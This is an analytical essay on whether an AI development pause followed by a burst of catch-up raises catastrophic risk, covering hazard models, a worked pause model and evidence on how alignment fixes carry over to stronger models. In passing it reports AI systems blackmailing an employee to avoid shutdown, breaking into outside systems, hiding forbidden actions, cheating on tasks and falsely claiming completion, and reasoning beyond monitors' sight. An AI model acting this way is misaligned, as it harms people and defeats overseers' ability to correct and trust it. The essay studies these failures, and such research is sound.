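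Some safety checks take a fixed amount of calendar time, which hiring more testers does not shorten. If it takes a month of ordinary use to find out how a new model behaves, a developer who builds one model a month can learn from each before building the next, but a developer who builds four a month will have started several more before the first results arrive.

Other checks are limited by staff. Suppose that each unit of progress produces one new model, that a testing team can thoroughly examine one model a month, and that a tested model adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard but an untested one adds 0.05. On path A, the team tests all twelve models and the total is 0.12. On path B, it tests three and misses nine, and the total is 0.03 + 0.45 = 0.48. This matches the result for z = 2, although the example does not square the speed. It suggests that z may not be a single number, because going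 faster would not raise the total until the pace exceeded one model a month and the team fell behind.

Changes can also interact. A new model and a new software tool might each be safe with existing technology but dangerous together. Developers who introduce one change a month can look for problems before the next arrives. Four changes in the same month form six pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. Accidents from such combinations would push z toward 2.

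The people who respond to accidents can be overloaded in a similar way. A security team that can contain one serious incident a week may cope easily with twelve spread over a year. If the same twelve happen within three months, they are more likely to overlap, and the team may fail to contain one because it is busy with another.

### Why it might be below 1

A burst may involve fewer steps, because developers might combine stored improvements and go from level 0 to level 12 with three new models instead of twelve. If every new model were equally dangerous regardless of the size of the advance, path B would have a quarter of path A's step hazard, as it would at z = 0. But a model that is far more capable than its predecessor is probably harder to predict, so one large step could easily be more dangerous than several small ones.

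Protection can also be cheaper when risks come at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics early. One monitoring system reduces the danger from every biological experiment underway by the same proportion, whether there are two experiments or twenty. An AI company's system for detecting dangerous behavior might likewise cover many models at once. Twenty experiments are still ten times as dangerous as two, so this doesn't lower z by itself. But the same spending on monitoring reduces more risk during a burst. If society responds by spending more, the hazard rises less than it would with unchanged precautions.

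In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model this response can be very strong. They imagine a planner who always chooses the best trade-off between consumption and safety. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard as long as

z < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where γ, which they take to be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. They illustrate another part of the paper with β = 2 and γ = 1.5, and those values would raise the threshold from 1 to 5. Before the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the threshold stays at 1.

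This result is not a reliable basis for judging a post-pause jump. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of how growth affects transition risk. They say their formula exaggerates the savings from facing several risks at once, because some protection, such as the safety equipment in each laboratory, has to be bought separately for each experiment. They also assume that policy is optimal. They write that the benefit of acceleration may shrink or disappear if it is not, and they cite researchers who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. During a three-month burst, governments and companies would have to tighten their precautions almost immediately to behave like the planner in the model.

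Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress makes catastrophe certain because safety policy does not speed up with it. The hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

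Another limit is that their main results concern a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including protective technologies such as vaccines. A jump after a pause would speed up AI above all. Defenses that depend on AI might keep pace, but those that depend on factories, clinical trials or legislation probably would not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised *Existential Risk and Growth* in December 2025, and the new abstract describes the growth rate that minimizes risk as typically positive and possibly high. In a passage quoted by 2PM, they again find that faster growth raises transition risk if hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. They add that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but that it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. This conclusion concerns the long-run pace of technology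 and does not show that a sudden burst is as safe as steady growth at the same average rate.

### Evidence on the exponent

Nobody appears to have measured z for AI. Gan sets it to 1 and names this as a limitation, noting that faster catch-up after a pause could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. Gan's companion papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), use the same form of step hazard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competing companies whose development work creates a risk of disaster. Each company advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, so the results can't show what happens when companies go faster.

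Measuring the exponent would be difficult even with good data. There has been no AI catastrophe to count, so researchers would have to use lesser incidents, such as models escaping from test environments. They could compare the number of incidents per unit of progress in slow and fast periods. But AI has been advancing faster as it has become more capable, so a rise in incidents might come from higher capability, higher speed or both. A better test would compare companies that passed through similar levels of capability at different speeds, though it would still have to account for how careful each company was. The risk of a catastrophe might also depend on speed differently from the risk of smaller incidents.

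## A worked model of pausing while computing power grows

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies state and step hazard to a single AI laboratory whose stock of chips keeps growing while it pauses. Growing computing power is the only cause of catch-up in the model, so one can calculate the size of the catch-up instead of assuming it.

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Without a pause, the laboratory takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The danger ends when F reaches 1, perhaps because AI that is still under control can then help to align its successors.

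### How the laboratory uses its chips

At full speed, the laboratory uses 45 percent of its computing power for serving customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months.

Capability research moves the frontier at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of a model of capability F. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. But φ rises tenfold between the milestones, since stronger models are better researchers. Together, the extra chips and better models make progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. The frontier takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three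 months to cover the second.

Safety research builds up safety knowledge, S, meaning methods of aligning, inspecting and testing models that lower the hazard of later ones. The hazard per month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of a model of capability F, and k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent share of computing power, a month of it lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Extra chips speed this up, but with strongly diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning comes from watching models the laboratory has already released, which needs no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so moving all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

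Serving customers has no direct effect on hazard in the model. It matters because chips that serve customers can't do either kind of research.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the group drafted in about a week in August 2026. The group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, and gave numbers only "for the sake of example". These included the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, and a guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group also guessed that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the risk to about 40 percent.

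Gan uses the 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is. If a 12-month pause at the start, with the stock of chips frozen, lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, then each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of later hazard. This probably overstates the effect of research time, because the AI Futures Project's system would both add research time and reward companies for choosing safer designs and withdrawing models that misbehave. The model also can't serve as evidence that safety research during a pause greatly reduces risk, because that was one of its inputs.

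Gan chose the other numbers, assuming that half the full-speed hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three-quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only three months to cross. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the overall risk, including the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

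The growth of computing power is easier to check. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which matches the model's doubling every six months. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power also grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. New global capacity was growing more slowly in October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its doubling time at nine months. The model's rate therefore fits a leading laboratory during a boom, but would be too high if a pause frightened investors away. Slower growth would mean a smaller overhang and less catch-up.

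### A pause that teaches nothing

Suppose safety research is useless, so S stays at 0. The laboratory pauses for a year at the first milestone, then returns to using half its chips for capability research. It now has four times as many chips, so it crosses the first levels twice as fast as it would have without the pause. The advantage shrinks as the laboratory catches up, and it crosses the last levels only 1.35 times as fast. It reaches the second milestone 5.2 months late, having made up 56 percent of the pause.

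Both paths cover the same range of capability, and step hazard in this model depends only on the distance covered. A pause can therefore change only the state hazard. Gan's equation 23 gives the change in cumulative hazard:

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

The first term, the exposure while waiting, is the length of the pause, δ, times h(F\*), the monthly state hazard of the model at which the laboratory stopped.

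The second term is the exposure saved after the pause, summed over all levels from F\* to 1. Without a pause, the laboratory would reach level F in month t₀(F) and spend t₀′(F) months there per unit of capability, so h(F) × t₀′(F) is the state hazard it would face at that level. The fraction that follows is the share of that time saved by the faster crossing. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, γ is its growth rate, and C is the amount by which it grows during the pause. For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1, and the fraction falls from 0.5 at the first level to 0.26 at the last.

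The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so pausing for a year at that model adds 0.0282. Moving through the later levels faster removes 0.201, or 29 percent of all the state hazard on the path without a pause. On net, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

The pause lowers the risk because the laboratory spends more time with a relatively safe model and less time with dangerous ones. If all models had the same state hazard, the pause would raise the risk, since the laboratory would finish later. A pause that starts too late also raises the risk. It avoids about the same amount of later exposure as an early one, but the exposure during the pause is greater because the laboratory stops at a more capable model. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts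 in month 12.8. By month 15, the frontier is about halfway up the range, the current model has a state hazard of about 0.05 a month, and a 12-month pause raises the risk by 7.7 points.

The size of the 4.72-point fall depends on how one removes safety knowledge from the model. With the original hazards and no safety knowledge, the full-speed risk would be 99.6 percent, so Gan scales the hazards down to bring it back to 75 percent. Without that scaling, the pause lowers the risk by only 0.46 points, although this roughly doubles the small chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If one scales the hazards down until the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the fall is about 2.7 points. The break-even month stays the same because both terms of the equation shrink in proportion.

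A more serious limitation is that the result assumes step hazard is proportional to speed (a speed exponent of 1). After a pause, the laboratory crosses every level faster than it would have without one, so any exponent above 1 adds step hazard that equation 23 leaves out. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a similar burst, with a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

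Extending Gan's formulas shows how much the exponent matters. The formulas also let us compare the laboratory that pauses with one that never pauses but cuts the share of its chips used for capability research from 50 to about 21 percent, so that both finish on the same date. In the table, the hazards at full speed are the same for both exponents, and safety research still has no effect.

| Speed exponent | Risk with a 12-month pause and catch-up | Risk with a constant cut in research |
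|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% |

The 70 percent figure is Gan's result, and the other three follow from the extended formulas. With an exponent of 1, the burst is clearly safer than slower progress that finishes on the same date, because the slower laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. With an exponent of 2, the burst is slightly more dangerous than slower progress, and both are riskier than going at full speed. The pause is safer than full speed only when the exponent is below about 1.6.

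### Learning first, then resuming at the old pace

If safety research works as well as Gan's fitted rate implies, what the laboratory does with its chips during the pause matters most. A 12-month pause lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points if the laboratory gives all its chips to customers, and by 55 points, to 20 percent, if it moves the chips from capability research to safety research. Both figures assume that after the pause the laboratory puts half its chips back into capability research and partly catches up.

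Catching up now increases the risk even when the speed exponent is 1. After nearly identical pauses, the risk is 20 percent for a laboratory that catches up and 15 percent for one that resumes at its old pace. The slower laboratory reaches the last levels, where the danger is greatest, about six months later, which gives it six more months of ordinary safety research. That research reduces the risk more than crossing those levels faster would.

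Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", takes this further. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken without the pause, one year late. Since it now has four times as many chips, it needs only one-eighth of them for the capability research that previously took half. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research. Capability does not jump after the pause, because the laboratory uses the overhang for protection instead of catching up.

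The policy is for a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be but wants to guarantee that the hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Learn-then-replay meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted rate. At that minimum, the laboratory gains enough knowledge to divide the final model's hazard by about 114, and the overall risk is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted rate. No policy can meet both limits if productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted rate, and Gan leaves open whether any can between 57 and 69 percent.

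Customers bear the loss from this policy. Gan measures the value of the services they receive as the square root of model quality times the computing power that serves them. The table compares three versions of the policy at the fitted rate. In all three, customers receive no services during the learning phase.

| Version | Months of learning | Chips for capability research, safety and customers afterward | Risk | Value lost over five years | Value lost over two years |
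|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare chips go to safety | 12 | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Safety keeps its usual share | 12 | 12.5%, 5%, 82.5% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Cheapest version that keeps both promises | 7.5 | 21%, 40%, 39% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The second version exceeds the monthly hazard limit, although its overall risk is low. Under the first, customers receive nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because the stock of chips keeps doubling, which makes the services after month 30 worth far more than those customers missed. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

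The assumption that the laboratory's stock of chips keeps doubling is hard to believe in this version. A laboratory without customers for 30 months would have little revenue to buy chips with, and the replay takes a small share of its computing power only if the stock grows. A government could pay for the chips, or the laboratory could choose a version that resumes serving customers sooner.

Some of the benefit also comes from doing more safety research, which does not require a pause. In the companion paper on computing power, Gan considers a laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to safety research, most of them early on, without changing its capability research. The frontier advances as fast as before, but the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months.

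The model also leaves out competitors, who could overtake a laboratory that uses only one-eighth of its chips for capability research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory has a reason to race because it gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival country that starts six months behind. At the start of a pause, the rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After both countries have paused for two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because its stock of chips has grown as well. The same growth that reduces the share of chips needed for the replay also makes it easier for a rival to break an agreement.

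### When early safety knowledge fades

Learn-then-replay depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge gained from weak models protects against strong ones. At the fitted rate, using every chip for safety research for a year removes 94 percent of the hazard of all later models, even though the laboratory can study only the first model during that year. In the basic version of the model, this knowledge never becomes outdated.

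Gan also tries a version in which knowledge becomes less useful as capability rises, so only half of what the laboratory knows at the first milestone still applies at the second. In another, safety research becomes three times as productive by the second milestone because stronger models are more useful to study or work with. The next table shows how much a 12-month pause lowers the risk in each case. During the pause, the laboratory moves the chips it uses for capability research to safety research, and afterward it resumes capability work at its old pace.

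| Knowledge still useful at the end | Productivity of safety research at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts in month 0 | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unchanged | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| All | Tripled | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Half | Unchanged | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Half | Tripled | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

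If early knowledge fades, the remaining risk roughly doubles, from 15 to 31 percent. Better timing removes very little of this added risk. Waiting is clearly worthwhile only if early knowledge fades and later research is also much more productive, and even then it lowers the risk by just three points. The AI Futures Project values late delay more, since smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan's results do not rule this out, because a productivity gain much larger than threefold could favor a later pause more strongly.

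Fading does more damage to the guarantee. If half the knowledge fades, learn-then-replay with all spare chips in safety stays within the limit on monthly hazard only if productivity is at least 107 percent of the fitted rate, up from 69 percent, so it would break the limit even if Gan's estimate of productivity were exactly right. Low productivity also makes simpler policies less effective. At a quarter of the fitted rate, a 12-month pause for safety research followed by catch-up lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 55.

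In all these cases the knowledge fades gradually. A sudden failure could be worse, for example if models above a certain level learned to deceive tests that had worked on all earlier models. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard lies in the upper half of the capability range, so a failure there could remove protection when the laboratory most needed it. Continuing safety research after the pause gives some protection against such a failure. At the lowest productivity for which the guarantee holds, the laboratory gains 59 percent of its safety knowledge during the 18-month replay, but it spends the first 15 months in the lower half of the range.

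## What safety research gains from time and from stronger models

In Gan's model, the value of a pause depends heavily on whether safety knowledge gained from weak models still protects against strong ones, and Gan had to assume an answer. Recent work on real models provides some evidence on this question, and also shows which parts of safety research mainly need time and which need a more capable model than researchers have now.

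### The learning cycle

Much alignment research follows a cycle. A developer builds a model, and researchers look for ways it misbehaves, work out why, and develop a fix. They then test whether the fix also works on the next model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one round of this cycle at Anthropic. It began with the Claude 4 models, the first that the company assessed for alignment during training. In one fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

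The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training in good behavior had rewarded misbehavior by mistake, whether training in other skills had produced it as a side effect, or whether the safety training had a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was chat, which was enough while people mainly used models for conversation. But Claude 4 could also act through software tools, and when it did, it apparently reverted to patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers tested fixes on existing models, and Anthropic used the best methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward.

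A pause and a jump affect each step of the cycle differently:

| Step | What mainly limits it | Effect of a pause | Effect of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a model | Computing power and capability research | No stronger models, but possibly new versions of existing ones | Fewer models between weak and strong |
| Find its failures | Staff for familiar failures, calendar time for those that emerge in use, capability for the rest | More time with the same models | Less time with each model |
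| Find the causes | Staff and computing power for experiments | More time | Less time |
| Develop a fix | Staff and computing power for experiments | More time | Less time |
| Test the fix on the next model | Access to a more capable model | Not possible until the pause ends | Fewer tests, with a larger gap between models |

Older models can have advantages as research subjects. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic finished pretraining both models before it published the blackmail test, so neither could have learned about the test from its pretraining data.

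Paths C and E both reach level 12 in month 15, so they leave the same total time for safety research. But C stays at level 0 for nine months and then advances 2 levels a month, while E advances 0.8 levels a month throughout. The next table shows how many months of research each path allows before it reaches a given level. "Similar models" are those no more than three levels below the given level.

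| Level reached | All research, path C | All research, path E | Research on similar models, path C | Research on similar models, path E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 3.75 | 10.5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 12 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 11.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

If research on weak models is just as useful for strong ones, path C is better prepared than path E at every level before 12, because it reaches each of those levels later. If research helps only with models up to three levels stronger than the ones studied, C is still better prepared at level 3, but by level 6 it has less than half as much relevant research as E.

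The result is similar if knowledge fades gradually, losing the same percentage of its value with each level. Path E is then better prepared for level 6 if research done at level 0 keeps less than about 28 percent of its value at level 6. For level 12, path E is better prepared if knowledge fades at all. The case for steady progress therefore depends largely on how much of its value safety research keeps at higher levels.

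### Why steady progress might teach more

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose starts from the idea that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a real system, see how it fails and improve it. A sudden jump weakens this feedback, because a method tested on one model has to work on a very different one. Belrose thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from fast, discontinuous progress, and that even moderate discontinuity makes the future significantly riskier.

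Belrose's evidence is the history of the field. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory and philosophical argument. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Large language models then gave researchers systems to experiment on. One result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to be helpful and harmless. Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because researchers have no evidence to refute them.

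This history shows that researchers need real systems to study, but it doesn't show that they need a steady supply of stronger ones. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose model worth studying. During a pause they would still have the strongest models ever built and could test many ideas on them. Belrose's warning applies better to theories about much more capable AI, which nobody could test until the pause ended. The progress since 2020 may also be less impressive than it looks. Human feedback made models behave well in conversation, but the blackmail results showed that this good behavior did not carry over to models acting on their own.

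Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also relies on gradual progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. If this holds, researchers can keep testing their methods as capability rises and discover mistaken assumptions that cause trouble only in stronger models. They can also prepare for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave preparing for more powerful AI until later.

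Without continuity, DeepMind would lose both. It would need methods that worked the first time on AI far stronger than any it had tested, and the plan does not try to provide such methods. Shah and colleagues give the extreme example of a single step from current chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. In that case, they think researchers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

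A jump after a pause would not necessarily break the continuity assumption, because it relates capability to inputs rather than to time. Shah and colleagues explicitly avoid relying on any limit to how fast AI progresses in calendar time. Suppose developers end a pause by training a series of models, each with moderately more computing power than the last. Progress could still be continuous in DeepMind's sense even if the whole series took only a few weeks. Researchers could test their methods at each stage but would have very little time to respond to what they found. If developers instead used the whole overhang in one training run, the inputs would jump and the assumption would no longer apply.

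### Why time might be worth more now than in 2023

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do all of these things, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into outside companies, and Amodei calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight.

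The blackmail research fits this account. A model that can only chat with a user cannot blackmail anyone by email, so researchers could not have found the failure by studying such a model for longer. Once they had models that could act as agents, they found the cause and developed fixes without waiting for stronger models.

Amodei's argument also lends support to a halt, although *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing infeasible and undesirable. It gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. None of these reasons implies that researchers would run out of things to learn from existing models. If researchers really do have a great deal to learn from current models, they could keep learning from them during a pause.

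But current models might also prove too weak to reveal the most important dangers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right, researchers can't learn everything they need from the failures of today's models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland also thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the help that AI companies expect from AI itself.

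### How far safety methods carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* shows that two fixes can do equally well on one test but differ greatly in how well they work in other situations. The researchers first trained Claude on scenarios resembling the test, using about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens, which are words or parts of words) in which it declined to misbehave. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3 percent, and scaling this training up to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 percent.

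They then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the tests as the 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

Details of the training data made a large difference. To prepare the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. Researchers are unlikely to predict such effects, but they can find them by testing many versions of the data on a model they already have. A pause would give them more time for these tests.

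Anthropic trained one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model, none of which had been trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. This is a particular danger in a long pause, when researchers could spend a year improving the same models on the same tests and end up with excellent scores but little protection against the next generation of models.

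There is also some evidence that good methods help later models. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 had also trained on scenarios similar to the test, so its score is weak evidence. The later models' scores are better evidence, although Anthropic changed other parts of their training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and that the methods might become less effective as models become more capable.

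Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested more directly whether fixes carry over to larger models. They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task measures success). For each failure, the agents worked on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on three to five public benchmarks.

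On a benchmark the agents never saw, their top method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The gains held when Chen and colleagues used the selected methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that training close to one test is a poor way to improve behavior more widely.

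In this experiment, the training method carried over to larger models, but the researchers had to apply it again to each one. That is still useful, because a developer could work out a method during a pause and use it on the first model afterward. But all of these models were small compared with frontier models, and a burst could cover a much wider range of capability. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks. Laboratories now use a lot of this training, in which a model learns by trial and error.

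Evidence from frontier models is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude had a perfect record on the blackmail test but still misbehaved in other ways. The best methods seem to generalize much further than the obvious ones, but not far enough for a developer to assume that a fix will work on a much stronger model.

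### What only stronger models reveal

Researchers can study many failures without a frontier model. All ten failures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues appear in models small enough to train on a single chip. But other problems emerge as capability rises. For example, people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but this works less well if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

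If developers had paused before these models existed, researchers might have spent the time improving a method that was about to become less reliable. They could also have worked on a replacement. Lindsey's team works on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, and researchers can develop these methods on existing models. But without the newer models, they would not know how soon they needed the replacement or whether it would still work on them.

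Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors is harder to study in advance. Shah and colleagues expect the difficulty to increase as the capability gap widens. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect more capable models to have more ways to misbehave. One is gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Researchers can imitate some of these dangers by building weaker models with deliberate flaws, but they then have to judge how closely the imitation resembles the real thing.

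Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also identify a weakness in the case for steady progress. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't rely on this, because if they wrongly judge a model safe, a developer could deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the mistake.

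Steady progress therefore mainly helps researchers understand failures that are both visible and survivable. The blackmail problem was both, since it appeared in a fictional test and the models involved were not capable enough for it to be catastrophic. Intermediate models are very valuable if dangerous failures usually appear first in such mild forms, but less so if the most dangerous ones stay hidden until a model is strong enough to do great damage.

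Nobody has measured how quickly research becomes less productive while capability stands still. For failures with a clear test, much of the benefit probably comes early. Anthropic's lookalike training greatly reduced misbehavior with about 30 million tokens, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it by only another two percentage points. Once a model's misbehavior rate on a test reaches zero, researchers need a harder test to measure further improvement.

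Other questions about existing models could occupy researchers for much longer. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents about Claude's constitution work better than the same material presented as chat. They also found that Claude answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, a discrepancy that remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Answering questions like these requires experiments but not necessarily a stronger model.

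A pause might also help with the most ambitious work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it has shifted toward research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it has to investigate misbehavior by current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where researchers can measure progress. With fewer new models to examine, some of these researchers could return to the slower work. That work might still prove too difficult, but a lack of stronger models would not be the main obstacle.

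### Whether AI researchers change the answer

AI could speed up the steps that depend on staff. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems as good as the top human experts could do this work much faster. Google DeepMind's plan also allows for AI to take over more safety tasks if progress accelerates.

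This would make a burst less harmful in one respect. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, the 1.5 months that path C spends between levels 9 and 12 would allow as much research as 15 months do now. Path E would still allow 2.5 times as much, but that would matter less if 15 months' worth were enough.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, running an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison somewhat favored the AI, since the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their performance,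 which suggests that they no longer need much direction for problems of this kind.

These problems were unusually suitable for automation because researchers could use benchmarks to check whether a fix had worked. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important judgments in alignment have no such check. Researchers must decide what indirect tests imply about how a model will behave, then combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes people are least likely to notice, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Some dishonesty is already easy to find. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time.

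Checking the work could therefore take longer than doing it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts at automated research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of technical jargon, and researchers who looked through the records often formed mistaken impressions. Some agents cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and others improved a measurement but missed the purpose of the research. People need calendar time to find such problems, and they have more of it during a pause than during a burst of progress.

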